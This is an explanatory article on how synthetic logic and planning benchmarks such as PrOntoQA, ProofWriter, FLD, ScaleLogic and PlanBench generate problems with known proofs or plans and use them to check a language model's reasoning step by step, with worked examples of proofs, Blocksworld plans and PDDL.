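# Generated logic and planning problems with known proofs: how they are built and how they are used to check a language model's reasoning step by step

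## Logic and planning problems that come with their own proof

A computer program can generate a logic or planning problem together with a correct step-by-step solution. Researchers use these problems to test language models, which usually write out their steps before answering. A second program can then use the known solution to check the model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test whose examples have four parts: a context, a query, a chain of thought, and a label. In one example, the context states that cats are carnivores, no carnivore is herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, mammals are vertebrates, vertebrates are animals, animals are multicellular, and Fae is a cat. The query is whether it is true or false that Fae is not herbivorous. The chain of thought is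 the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, and the correct chain here has five sentences. The label is the answer, in this case "True". Saparov and He showed each model eight solved questions in this format, then a ninth for which the model had to supply the chain and label.

| Sentence in the chain | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fae is a cat. | the context |
| 2. Cats are carnivores. | the context |
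| 3. Fae is a carnivore. | sentences 1 and 2 |
| 4. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | the context |
| 5. Fae is not herbivorous. | sentences 3 and 4 |

Sentences 1, 2 and 4 are premises. A premise is a fact or rule stated in the problem, which a proof may use without proving it. "Fae is a cat" is a fact about one individual, and "cats are carnivores" is a rule about all of them. Sentences 3 and 5 are conclusions, and both come from modus ponens, the rule that from "all A are B" and "x is A" concludes "x is B". In logical notation, sentence 3 follows from ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) and cat(fae), which together give carnivore(fae). (The word "rule" does double duty in this literature. It can mean a general statement in the problem or, as with modus ponens, a pattern of inference.)

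A proof is a set of rule applications leading from the premises to the statement being proved. Fae's proof has two, both modus ponens. The gold proof is the correct proof that the generator stores with the problem. The model writes a candidate proof, which may not be valid. The problem is based on an ontology, a set of concepts with "is a kind of" relations and properties. Here the concepts form a single chain from cat through carnivore, mammal and vertebrate to animal, and properties such as "warm-blooded" are attached to concepts in the chain. The generator made the proof by starting at "cat" and moving up the chain.

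An auditor who sees only the answer "True" cannot tell whether the model reached it by these steps. With the full chain, the auditor can check whether each sentence appears in the context or follows from earlier sentences. Saparov and He give several faulty variants of the Fae chain. In one, the model writes that every carnivore is a cat, which no premise supports. In another, it goes from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal", a valid inference that doesn't help answer the question about herbivores. A model could still end either chain with "True", and with only two possible answers, a guess would be right half the time.

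A model could also do much better than chance without reasoning. The word "herbivorous" occurs once in the context, as "not herbivorous", and the query uses the same phrase. A model can answer "True" by matching the two, without using the facts about Fae or cats. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they mainly studied, got nearly every label right on questions that allowed this shortcut, so the generator adds a sentence to the context that gives an unrelated concept the opposite property. The printed example lacks that sentence. It also agrees with common knowledge about cats, and most PrOntoQA questions avoid this problem by using invented kinds such as "wumpus".

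Some questions have no proof either way. Suppose the query were whether Fae is nocturnal, and the context contained nothing about it. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that can't be proved from the premises counts as false, so the answer is "False" (and "Fae is not nocturnal" comes out true). Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "Unknown". *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes datasets built under both conventions. The choice matters to an auditor because a "False" that rests on the closed-world assumption has no chain of inferences behind it, only the failure of every attempt to prove the statement, and confirming it means searching everything the premises imply. PrOntoQA avoids the problem because each query is either the conclusion of the stored proof or its negation.

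A planning problem consists of an initial situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The solution, called a plan, is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Like a proof, a plan can be checked step by step, because a program can execute the actions in order and stop at the first one whose conditions do not hold.

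### Why human-written questions are hard to check step by step

The main result reported for a reasoning test is usually answer accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this figure does little to show what a model did on a particular problem. They want evaluators to check the steps too, mechanically where the subject permits, and to treat a judge's opinion as weaker evidence.

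Models can reach correct answers to competition mathematics problems through unsound reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked mathematics graduate students with competition experience to read solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models were right 80.1% of the time, but the readers found the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of cases. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models produced 13 correct answers, none with a sound argument. Guessing, in which a model spotted a pattern in a few cases and assumed it held in general, was common enough to get its own error category. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so these percentages can't be used to judge current systems. Such percentages are still as difficult to obtain, however, since the study needed expert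 readers and three rounds of review for 204 problems.

To save work, people can write down the correct steps once and compare every model's steps with them. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined how good such reference steps are, using P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with derivations by human annotators. Each step in a derivation cites the premises or earlier steps it rests on. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver then tested whether each one followed from what it cited. Only 202 of 386 derivations (52.3%) passed at every step.

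Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 did follow once the solver had the full set of premises, so the annotator had cited too few premises or the wrong ones. Ansari and Liza checked the other 39 by hand and found 21 human reasoning errors, 11 mistranslations and 7 annotation errors in the dataset. The translation also adds some noise, since 46 of the translations were faithful in a sample of 50 steps that had passed. Even so, anyone who grades a model against references like these will find some disagreements in which the reference is wrong.

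People who judge steps directly, without a reference, do not agree very well either. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected five judgements on each of about 1,200 chains that models had written for general-knowledge questions. On whether a step followed logically from the ones before it, agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 18% of the chains, at least one step had no label that three annotators shared. Annotators disagreed partly because the steps mix facts with inferences. If a chain gives a wrong population for Texas and then correctly concludes which of its two figures is larger, it is unclear whether the last step should count as right. Jacovi and colleagues had to split the task into one for logic and one for facts to get usable judgements.

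A generated problem has no such mixture, because everything a solver may use is in the context and the same procedure produces both the question and the reference. This also makes it easier to check many steps. Jacovi and colleagues' annotators labelled about 4,200 steps. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited about 89,000, from 1,768 chains that had reached a correct answer on freshly generated logic problems, and found that 94.6% of the steps were logically entailed. The model had been rewarded in training only for its final answers, so this result was not guaranteed. An entailed step may still contribute nothing to the proof, as with "Fae is a mammal".

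Another weakness of human-written questions is that they circulate on the web with their answers and end up in training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off the problems in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test, after the first 60% of the text. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench newer than the model, it completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2.0% correctly. Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator for random arithmetic expressions to produce questions that could not have been in any model's training data.

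New questions keep a model from having seen the test items, but the model may still have seen very many items of the same type. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish these two cases and suggest that after ten thousand similar problems, the next one may require little more than habit. Generated tests are, if anything, more exposed to this problem than human-written ones, because the program that writes the test can also write unlimited practice material.

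The remaining difficulty is that a model can guess the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to answer multiple-choice tests from the options alone. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 83% on the two-option test TruthfulQA v2. These figures show that a model can get a fair number of answers right without seeing the question. They don't measure how much such cues raise the score of a model that does see it, since that model may not use them. The Fae example has the same defect, as its matching "not herbivorous" shows, but it is easier to fix because changing one procedure in the generator repairs every question.

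### The four parts of a test

All tests of this kind have four parts. A generator draws a random problem in formal notation. A renderer turns the formulas into sentences. A stored proof or a checking program determines what counts as correct. A scorer converts the model's output back into formal steps and grades it.

PrOntoQA generates an ontology and a proof, then uses a small grammar to turn them into sentences. The scorer runs the same grammar in reverse to convert each sentence of the model's chain into a logical formula, then checks whether the formula follows from what came before and whether it belongs to the gold proof. The conversion works because the sentences are plain. A sentence that cannot be parsed counts as incorrect even if its reasoning is valid, so the scores depend partly on whether the model follows the style of the eight solved examples it is given.

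*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) assembles the corresponding parts for planning. A problem generator supplies initial situations and goals, a translator converts between formal notation and English, and a conventional planning program finds a reference plan. A plan validator grades a plan by executing it action by action and reporting whether each action is allowed and whether the goal is reached.

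The validator can accept a correct plan that differs from the stored one. In one of their examples, from the block-stacking domain Blocksworld, the stored plan takes four actions. GPT-4 wrote six because it first moved a red block to the table unnecessarily. The plan passed because every action was permitted and the goal was met, but a comparison with the stored plan would have failed it. A correct proof can also differ from the gold one, so a scorer for logic problems needs some way to credit it.

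### From RuleTaker to the 2026 audits

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson introduced RuleTaker in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Most earlier synthetic tests required only one rule. For example, given that sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, the model had to say what Gertrude is afraid of. RuleTaker's generator sampled small sets of facts and rules, derived everything that followed from them, and asked true-or-false questions up to five inferences deep under the closed-world assumption. Clark and colleagues trained a model to 99% accuracy on these questions but left open whether this was reasoning. ProofWriter, released by the same institute in December 2020, required the model to write out a proof with its answer. Its datasets stored every possible proof, more than 3,000 for some questions. PlanBench and PrOntoQA, both from 2022, tested large general-purpose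 models given only one or a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) point out that a stored five-step proof shows that five steps are enough, but not whether all five are needed. In Fae's problem, for example, a solver allowed to combine general statements can conclude that no cat is herbivorous and apply that to Fae without establishing that she is a carnivore. Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets for steps that no proof can avoid. ProofWriter's five-step problems had 4.7 such steps on average, while those in FLD×2, a corpus built for training, had about two.

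## Generating a deduction problem and its proof

A generator can write the facts and rules first and then look for a statement they prove, or it can write a proof first and build the facts and rules around it. RuleTaker and ProofWriter start from the facts and rules, while FLD and ScaleLogic, the generator behind *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, start from the proof. PrOntoQA falls in between. Starting from the facts and rules lets a program find every proof of an answer but gives it little control over how long those proofs are. Starting from a proof lets it set the proof's length exactly, but it may miss a shorter proof of the same statement.

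### Starting from the facts and rules

Clark and colleagues generate RuleTaker's questions in five stages. A "theory" here means the facts and rules of one problem.

1. Sample a theory. Draw a few names and attributes (and, in half of the data, relations such as "chases"), and combine them at random into 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules.
2. Derive everything that follows. Apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the known facts, and repeat until a round produces nothing new. Keep a record of the proofs.
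3. Check the depth. If no conclusion takes as many successive inferences as the dataset calls for, discard the theory and return to stage 1.
4. Pick the questions. At each depth from 0 (the theory states the fact outright) up to the target, take one conclusion as a true statement and negate one to get a false statement. Then add the same number of questions about facts that the theory does not prove.
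5. Turn the theory and the questions into English with templates.

Clark and colleagues print an example with ten facts about four people. Alan is blue, rough and young. Bob is big and round. Charlie is big, blue and green, and Dave is green and rough. The example also has four rules: big people are rough, rough people are green, anyone round and big is blue, and anyone young and round is kind.

In the first round of stage 2, Bob and Charlie become rough because they are big, Bob becomes blue because he is round and big, and Alan becomes green because he is rough. In the second round Bob becomes green because he is now rough. A third round adds no new facts. The rule about kindness never applies because nobody is both young and round, so "Bob is kind" counts as false under the closed-world assumption. Of the five new facts, only "Bob is green" takes two inferences. The program could therefore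 use this theory for a dataset with a maximum depth of two, but would discard it and generate another if the maximum were three.

Clark and colleagues call this way of getting depth "naive", and it wastes a lot of sampling, but it makes the depth labels reliable. The program finds all the proofs for each provable question and labels the question with the depth of the shallowest one, so a question at depth five has no shallower proof by the same kind of rule application.

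Stage 2 is feasible only because the rules are simple. Each has one or two conditions, one conclusion and at most one variable. That is enough to express that big people are rough, but not that the father of someone's father is their grandfather, which would take three variables. With only a few individuals and attributes, a theory has fewer than 100 possible facts, so the derivation has to stop.

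### ProofWriter's logic and its stored proofs

Tafjord and colleagues reuse this procedure for ProofWriter and define what counts as true. The definition comes from Datalog, a language for querying databases with rules. A fact is true if the theory states it, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true.

This definition gives no way for a statement to be false, so rules with "not" among their conditions need a further convention. The closed-world version of ProofWriter uses negation as failure, which counts a person as "not kind" if there is no proof that the person is kind. For example, a theory might contain one fact, that Erin is young, and three rules adapted from an example by Tafjord and colleagues: anyone young and not kind is big, anyone blue is kind, and anyone big and young is quiet. Nothing proves that Erin is blue, so nothing proves that she is kind. By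 negation as failure she is not kind, so she is big. Since she is both big and young, she is also quiet.

In the open-world version, "Erin is not kind" needs its own proof. The theory provides none, so the first rule does not apply and "Erin is quiet" is Unknown. Theories in this version may contain negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, both of which the closed-world version forbids as redundant.

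Adding a premise can also invalidate a closed-world proof. If we add the fact that Erin is blue, it follows that she is kind, and the proof that she is quiet no longer holds, even though all its premises are still there. An open-world proof remains valid after such additions because each step depends only on the facts and the rule it uses.

ProofWriter stores each proof as a graph whose nodes are facts and rules. An arrow runs from a fact to a rule if the fact satisfies one of the rule's conditions, and from a rule to the fact it yields. Each path through the proof begins at a stated fact, or at a negation-as-failure fact such as "Erin is not kind", and ends at the statement being proved.

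A language model writes text from left to right, so Tafjord and colleagues also needed a way to write the graph on one line. Here is their encoding of a three-step proof that Charlie is quiet:

`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

The line runs backwards from the conclusion. The sign `#` means "follows from", `%` attaches a conclusion to the rule that yields it, and `&` announces that two conditions follow. The notation puts each sign before the things it connects, which removes the need for brackets. It decodes as follows:

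- Rule 18 (anyone big and young is quiet) yields conclusion 1, "Charlie is quiet". Its two conditions are fact 5, "Charlie is big", and conclusion 2.
- Rule 12 (kind people are young) yields conclusion 2, "Charlie is young", from conclusion 3.
- Rule 11 (anyone blue is kind) yields conclusion 3, "Charlie is kind", from fact 16, "Charlie is blue".

The line ends with a list of the three conclusions in words, since they aren't in the theory. If the question repeats a stated fact, the proof is just that fact's label. If no proof exists, the entry is "None". When a question had several proofs, Tafjord and colleagues trained their model on one of the shortest, chosen at random.

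The data come in five sets named after the greatest depth of their questions: D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5 (there is no D4). These are the figures for the closed-world version:

| Set | Theories | Questions | Derivable facts per theory (mean) | Deepest derivable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 27,020 | 100,002 | 1.0 | 8 |
| D1 | 12,965 | 100,012 | 1.9 | 6 |
| D2 | 9,138 | 100,014 | 3.3 | 5 |
| D3 | 7,067 | 100,024 | 5.1 | 7 |
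| D5 | 4,935 | 100,030 | 9.8 | 10 |

The open-world sets are almost the same size. The deeper sets need fewer theories because each theory supplies questions at more depths, with up to four questions per theory in D0 and up to 24 in D5. The number in a set's name limits the depth of its questions but not of its theories. For example, D0 contains a fact eight inferences deep that no question covers.

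The name D5 also doesn't describe the typical test question, since only one in ten requires five inferences. The test set has roughly 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and another 8,000 with no proof, so an average score on D5 mostly reflects performance on easier questions.

### Starting from the proof

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, raise two objections to RuleTaker's method. A separate solver finds the proofs, so the designer can't choose which inference rules appear in them. And because the proofs turn up by chance, the designer can't set their depth or the number of facts they start from. Their own generator, FLD, reverses the order of work:

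1. Sample a proof, as a chain or a tree with the final conclusion at its root.
2. State the leaves of the proof, the facts and rules it starts from, as the premises of the problem.
3. Add distractors, which are premises that the proof does not need.
4. Choose the answer. Ask about the root for a true statement or about its negation for a false one. For an unknown one, leave out part of what the proof needs.
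5. Turn the premises and the question into sentences.

This procedure can also produce "Bob is green". With a target of two steps, the program starts with that statement and picks a rule that would yield it, "rough people are green". To prove "Bob is rough", it adds the rule "big people are rough", which leaves "Bob is big" to be supported. The proof now has two steps, so the program adds "Bob is big" to the problem as a fact, alongside the two rules. As distractors, it might add that Bob is round and that anyone young and round is kind. The result is a smaller version of RuleTaker's problem with the same two-step proof, and the program discarded nothing while generating it.

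But if the distractors had been "Bob is round" and "round people are green", it would take only one step to prove that Bob is green. The planted depth, the number of steps in the proof that the generator sampled, would still be two, so the problem would be labeled incorrectly. RuleTaker's exhaustive derivation would have found the shorter proof. A generator that starts from the proof needs another safeguard, such as a restriction on distractors or a separate certificate that the steps are necessary.

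**PrOntoQA.** Saparov and He sample the rules before the proof, as RuleTaker does, but they arrange the rules along a single chain of 3 to 10 concepts, like the one in Fae's problem, so the program can build the proof without searching. It picks a starting concept at random, invents an individual of that kind, and walks up the chain one concept at a time until the proof is one step short of its target length. The last step leads either to the next concept or to a property of the current one. The concepts that the walk never reaches stay in the context, together with the added sentence that blocks the matching shortcut.

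The chain leaves only one way to reach the conclusion by modus ponens, so the program never has to derive everything that follows from the premises. It also makes the search easy, because a solver that has established that Fae is a carnivore has at most two sensible next steps. It can conclude that Fae is a mammal or that Fae has the property given for carnivores.

Saparov and He measure length in hops, where a hop is one use of modus ponens. In natural deduction, the textbook system of small inference rules, each hop would be two steps. The first applies the general rule to the individual ("if Fae is a cat, Fae is a carnivore") and the second draws the conclusion. A step count is therefore meaningful only if the calculus, or set of inference rules, is stated. In the written chain, a proof of *n* hops takes 2*n* + 1 sentences, so a five-hop proof takes eleven. These are the starting fact,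 then a rule and a conclusion for each hop.

The main settings are the number of hops (1, 3 or 5) and the order of the sentences in the context. In bottom-up order, the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, as in Fae's problem. In top-down order, they appear in reverse. One five-hop problem asks whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. Its context opens with a rule about vumpuses, which the proof never reaches, and the first rule the proof needs comes much later. The logic is the same in both orders, so a difference in scores reflects how a model handles sentence order. Another setting controls whether the concepts are invented, real and correctly related, or real but with scrambled relations. Saparov and He generated 400 questions for each combination.

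Morishita and colleagues built **FLD** to generate proofs with more variety than modus ponens allows. The program builds a proof tree from inference rules that the user lists in a file. At each move, it picks a rule at random and adds it to the tree. A forward move derives a new conclusion from the current one and makes the tree deeper, while a backward move adds premises that support an existing leaf and makes the tree wider. The numbers of forward and backward moves determine the tree's depth and number of leaves.

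By default the file contains the basic inference rules of first-order logic, which is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Morishita and colleagues justify this choice with Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, which implies that a chain of basic rules can reproduce any valid inference rule. For example, the file doesn't need a rule for getting from "F implies G" and "G implies H" to "F implies H", because several smaller steps give the same result. This is a reason to expect training on FLD to help with other kinds of deduction. It also means that an FLD proof can take several steps where a person would write one.

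Once the tree has its shape, the program fills the slots with formulas, each combining up to three simple statements. It makes distractors by rearranging the real premises. If the proof uses "A and B imply C", a distractor might be "A and C imply B", which looks similar but doesn't help. To make a problem whose answer is "unknown", the program deletes some of the leaves. This breaks the original proof, but the remaining premises and distractors may still allow a different one, so the "unknown" label needs to be checked.

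**ScaleLogic** has a stricter way of making statements unprovable. It generates multiple-choice questions in which exactly one candidate conclusion follows from the premises. It samples the candidates, four by default, and builds a proof backwards from each. At each step, it takes an unsupported statement, invents a rule that would yield it, and adds the rule's conditions to the list of statements that still need support. At the target depth, it states the remaining statements as facts.

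Each of the four candidates now has a proof. The program keeps one proof intact and breaks each of the others by changing one randomly chosen premise. It either deletes the premise or, in versions with negation, reverses one statement inside it, so that "Alice is a cat" becomes "Alice is not a cat". Each wrong option therefore still has a nearly complete proof, and a solver may have to work through many steps of it to find the gap.

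Damaging one premise is enough to make the conclusion unprovable, because each new condition uses a predicate, such as "is a cat", that occurs nowhere else in the problem, so every statement has only one derivation. The program also adds as many as five distracting rules. Each must have either new conditions, so that it can never apply, or new conclusions, so that it can't help prove anything else. The program could not add "Round people are green" to Bob's problem, because "round" and "green" both already occur there. These restrictions make the problems somewhat less realistic, because a solver working backwards through the simpler versions finds only one rule, apart from distractors, that could yield each statement.

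### Adding "and", "or", cases and contradiction

ScaleLogic has one control for depth and another for expressiveness, meaning the range of logical words that rules may use. It comes in five versions, each of which includes everything in the earlier ones.

| Version | What a premise can now look like | What changes in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Alice is a cat, Alice is a mammal. | Each step has one condition, so a proof is a chain. |
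| + "and" | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, Alice is a mammal. | A step can have two conditions, and each needs its own support. |
| + "not" | If Alice is a mammal, Alice is not a bird. | After building the proof, the program reverses each statement with probability 0.5, everywhere it occurs. |
| + "or" | If Alice is a pet, Alice is a cat or a dog. | The program has to deal with the alternative it did not want. |
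| + "for all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal. | The program can use the same rule again for a second individual. |

When rules can join conditions with "and", the proof can be a tree instead of a chain, and its depth may no longer equal its number of steps. ScaleLogic measures depth in levels and also caps the total number of rules. A chain with three levels starts from one fact and has three rule applications. If every rule has two conditions, a tree with three levels starts from eight facts and has seven rule applications, and a tree with *D* levels has 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1. Problems labeled "depth 5" by two different generators may therefore require very different numbers of steps.

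Rules with "or" in their conclusion are harder to handle. Suppose the program is building support for "Alice is a cat" and chooses the rule that a pet is a cat or a dog, together with the fact that Alice is a pet. These premises prove only that Alice is a cat or a dog. ScaleLogic repairs the proof in one of two ways. It can add a premise that excludes the alternative, such as "Alice is not a dog". Or it can use proof by cases, where both alternatives lead to the same conclusion. For example, if the aim was to show that Alice is a mammal, a rule that dogs are mammals completes the proof whether she is a cat or a dog.

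The separate controls showed that depth alone is a poor measure of difficulty. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, the training a model needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to depth when the problems used only implication, and as depth to the power 2.6 when they used every logical word.

PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 extension of PrOntoQA, includes proof by contradiction, which ScaleLogic leaves out. In such a proof, the solver assumes the opposite of what it wants to show and derives an impossibility. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) lists the dataset's six inference rules. They are modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", taking an "and" statement apart, weakening a statement by adding an "or", arguing by cases, and arguing by contradiction.

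Cases and contradiction differ from the other four rules because they involve temporary assumptions. Whatever the solver derives from a line such as "suppose Alex is a cat" holds only until the assumption is withdrawn, and the line itself is neither a premise nor a consequence of earlier lines. A generator that uses these rules must therefore record where each assumption begins and ends, as must a program that checks a model's chain. These rules also make the text longer. Hsiao and Dutta gave most of their models eight solved examples before each question, but gave the GPT-2 models only three because their 1,024-token input limit was too small for the contradiction problems.

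These rules suit a generator that starts from the proof. RuleTaker's method depends on listing everything that follows from a theory, and that list becomes infinite if a solver can weaken "Bob is big" to "Bob is big or Bob is kind" and keep adding alternatives. The designer would have to limit the length of formulas, or abandon the list and check individual questions with a theorem prover.

### Checking the labels

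A generator can contain bugs, which produce wrong answers in the test. Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in RuleTaker's data, all in the theories that used negation.

- Some theories contained negative facts, such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negative conclusions. Datalog does not allow either. One of the example theories that Clark and colleagues print has this fault, since it includes the fact that the bald eagle does not eat the dog.
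- Some rules had a variable that appeared only in a negative condition, as in "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy." Applying this rule takes a list of everyone who exists, which the theory does not supply.
- The program that checked for stratification had a bug and let a few bad theories through. A theory is stratified if no fact depends, through any chain of rules, on its own negation.

The third fault is the most serious because it can leave a question without a definite answer. Consider the rules "if Bob is not red, Bob is blue" and "if Bob is not blue, Bob is red". If Bob is only red, the first rule does not apply and the second implies that he is red. If he is only blue, the second rule does not apply and the first implies that he is blue. Both outcomes fit the theory, so any stored answer to "Is Bob red?" is arbitrary. Clark and colleagues knew about this problem and had written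 the check to exclude it.

Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the theories without the faults, keeping the same distribution of sizes and rule types. They describe the inconsistencies as minor, and the effect on published scores was probably small, but the inconsistencies were not apparent from the 99% accuracy of Clark and colleagues' model.

An independent solver protects against errors better than a second look at the same code. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* used Z3, an automated solver, to check 1,000 problems from each of its configurations. Z3 confirmed that in every problem the marked candidate followed from the premises and none of the others did. To show that a candidate does not follow, the solver has to establish that all the premises could be true while the candidate is false. This rules out every valid argument for the candidate, including kinds that the generator never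 uses, so the check would expose a "wrong" option that accidentally follows from the premises. It does not show that the correct option's proof is the shortest one.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, use a theorem prover, Prover9, to help generate the problems in their dataset, ProverQA. The program starts from a goal and works backwards. Suppose the goal is a statement *f*₃, which the program has set to true. The program samples an expression that contains it, such as "if *f*₁ and *f*₂, then *f*₃", and Prover9 works out which truth values the other statements need. In this case, both must be true. The program then supports *f*₁ in the same way, perhaps with "if *f*₅, then exactly one of *f*₁ and *f*₄", which yields *f*₁ if *f*₅ is true and *f*₄ is false. The process repeats until the proof has enough steps. Because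 Prover9 works out the truth values, the program can mix logical words freely without a special repair for each one, such as the repair ScaleLogic needs for "or".

The prover also helps with distractors. Some of ProverQA's distractors concern a different individual. Others are rules that are connected to the real proof but lead to no conclusion, such as "if exactly one of *d*₁ and *d*₂ holds, then *f*₁", where *d*₁ is true and the premises don't determine whether *d*₂ is. A solver has to work through such a rule to see that it doesn't establish *f*₁.

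Qi and colleagues argue for starting from the goal mainly because random premises tend not to fit together. Their example is a Sawyer who is a poet, comes from Mars and is a large Maine Coon cat. The problem is meaning more than logic, since a prover would find no contradiction in these premises. It matters to them because a language model turns ProverQA's formulas into everyday English, where nonsense stands out. ProverQA has 1,500 problems in three equal groups, with proofs of 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 9 steps. The longest group also requires using rules in reverse, concluding that *f*₁ is false from "if *f*₁ then *f*₂" and the falsity of *f*₂.

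ProverQA's problems come with their formulas, so a prover can test both the stored answer and a model's steps. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a model to write each step's conclusion in formal notation and list the premises and earlier steps it relied on. A prover then tested each step separately. The model received the full reward only if its answer was right and every step passed. If the answer was right but a step failed, it received 30% of the reward.

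These checks apply to formulas, but the model under test usually reads sentences. If the language model that writes ProverQA's English mistranslates a rule, the stored answer is still correct for the formulas but may be wrong for the English problem.

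## Generating a planning problem and checking a plan

A proof step only adds a conclusion to what is already established, but an action in a plan can also make true facts false. For example, once a robot arm has picked up a block, the block is no longer on the table. A plan checker therefore has to track which facts are true after every action, which requires an exact statement of what each action does.

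*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) points out that several early tests of language models used everyday tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen, with no agreed model of the kitchen. People then tended to accept a plan that sounded plausible, even if nobody could have carried it out.

### States, actions and goals

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact missing from the set counts as false (the closed-world assumption). An action's preconditions are facts that the state must contain before the action can be taken, and its effects add some facts to the state and delete others. The possible facts and actions make up the domain. The goal lists facts that must be true at the end, and any fact it doesn't list can be true or false.

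If a state *s* contains all the preconditions of an action *a*, the next state is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action to a state first removes the facts that the action deletes, then inserts the facts that it adds. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state where it is applied and the final state contains every goal fact.

In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. There are five kinds of fact: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, a block is clear, the arm is holding a block, and the arm is empty. "Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block and the arm is not holding it. These are the four actions:

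| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is on the table, *x* is clear, arm is empty | arm holds *x* | *x* is on the table, *x* is clear, arm is empty |
| Put down *x* | arm holds *x* | *x* is on the table, *x* is clear, arm is empty | arm holds *x* |
| Stack *x* on *y* | arm holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, arm is empty | arm holds *x*, *y* is clear |
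| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, arm is empty | arm holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, arm is empty |

Planning programs read such definitions in PDDL, the standard formal language for stating planning problems. *Text2World* (2025) prints the whole domain in PDDL. With slightly different names, the action of picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
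  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

The variable `?x` stands for any block, and `not` marks the facts that the action deletes. If picking up a block did not delete the fact that it is clear, the arm could stack the block on itself.

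### A plan with six actions

Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The following plan works:

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (initial state) | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; arm empty |
| 1. Unstack C from A | A and B on the table; A and B clear; arm holds C |
| 2. Put down C | A, B and C on the table; all three clear; arm empty |
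| 3. Pick up B | A and C on the table; A and C clear; arm holds B |
| 4. Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; arm empty |
| 5. Pick up A | B on C; C on the table; B clear; arm holds A |
| 6. Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; arm empty |

The final state contains both goal facts. No plan can be shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

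AI researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly and have used it since the 1970s to show why a planner can't just pursue one goal at a time. A solver that starts with "A on B" covers B, which still has to move onto C. If it starts by putting B straight onto C, it leaves A under two blocks.

### Generating problems and storing plans

Valmeekam and colleagues generate each PlanBench problem before its solution, as in RuleTaker. A program samples an initial state and a goal in PDDL, and a planner then searches for a plan to store. A translator turns the PDDL into English with a template for each kind of fact and each action. For the main set, Valmeekam and colleagues produced 600 Blocksworld problems, using the planner Fast Downward. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same generator with another planner, Fast-Forward, to make 9,132 problems with 3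 to 12 blocks.

Barring bugs, the planner's plan is valid, since the program only considers actions that the domain allows. *PDDLCoder* (2026), a system in which a language model writes PDDL files, tests the files with a Fast Downward setting that returns the first plan it finds, which is quick but doesn't guarantee the shortest plan. A test that asks for shortest plans needs a planner that guarantees them. When the search has a time limit (one minute in *PDDLCoder*), failure to find a plan is weak evidence that none exists, because the planner may just have needed more time.

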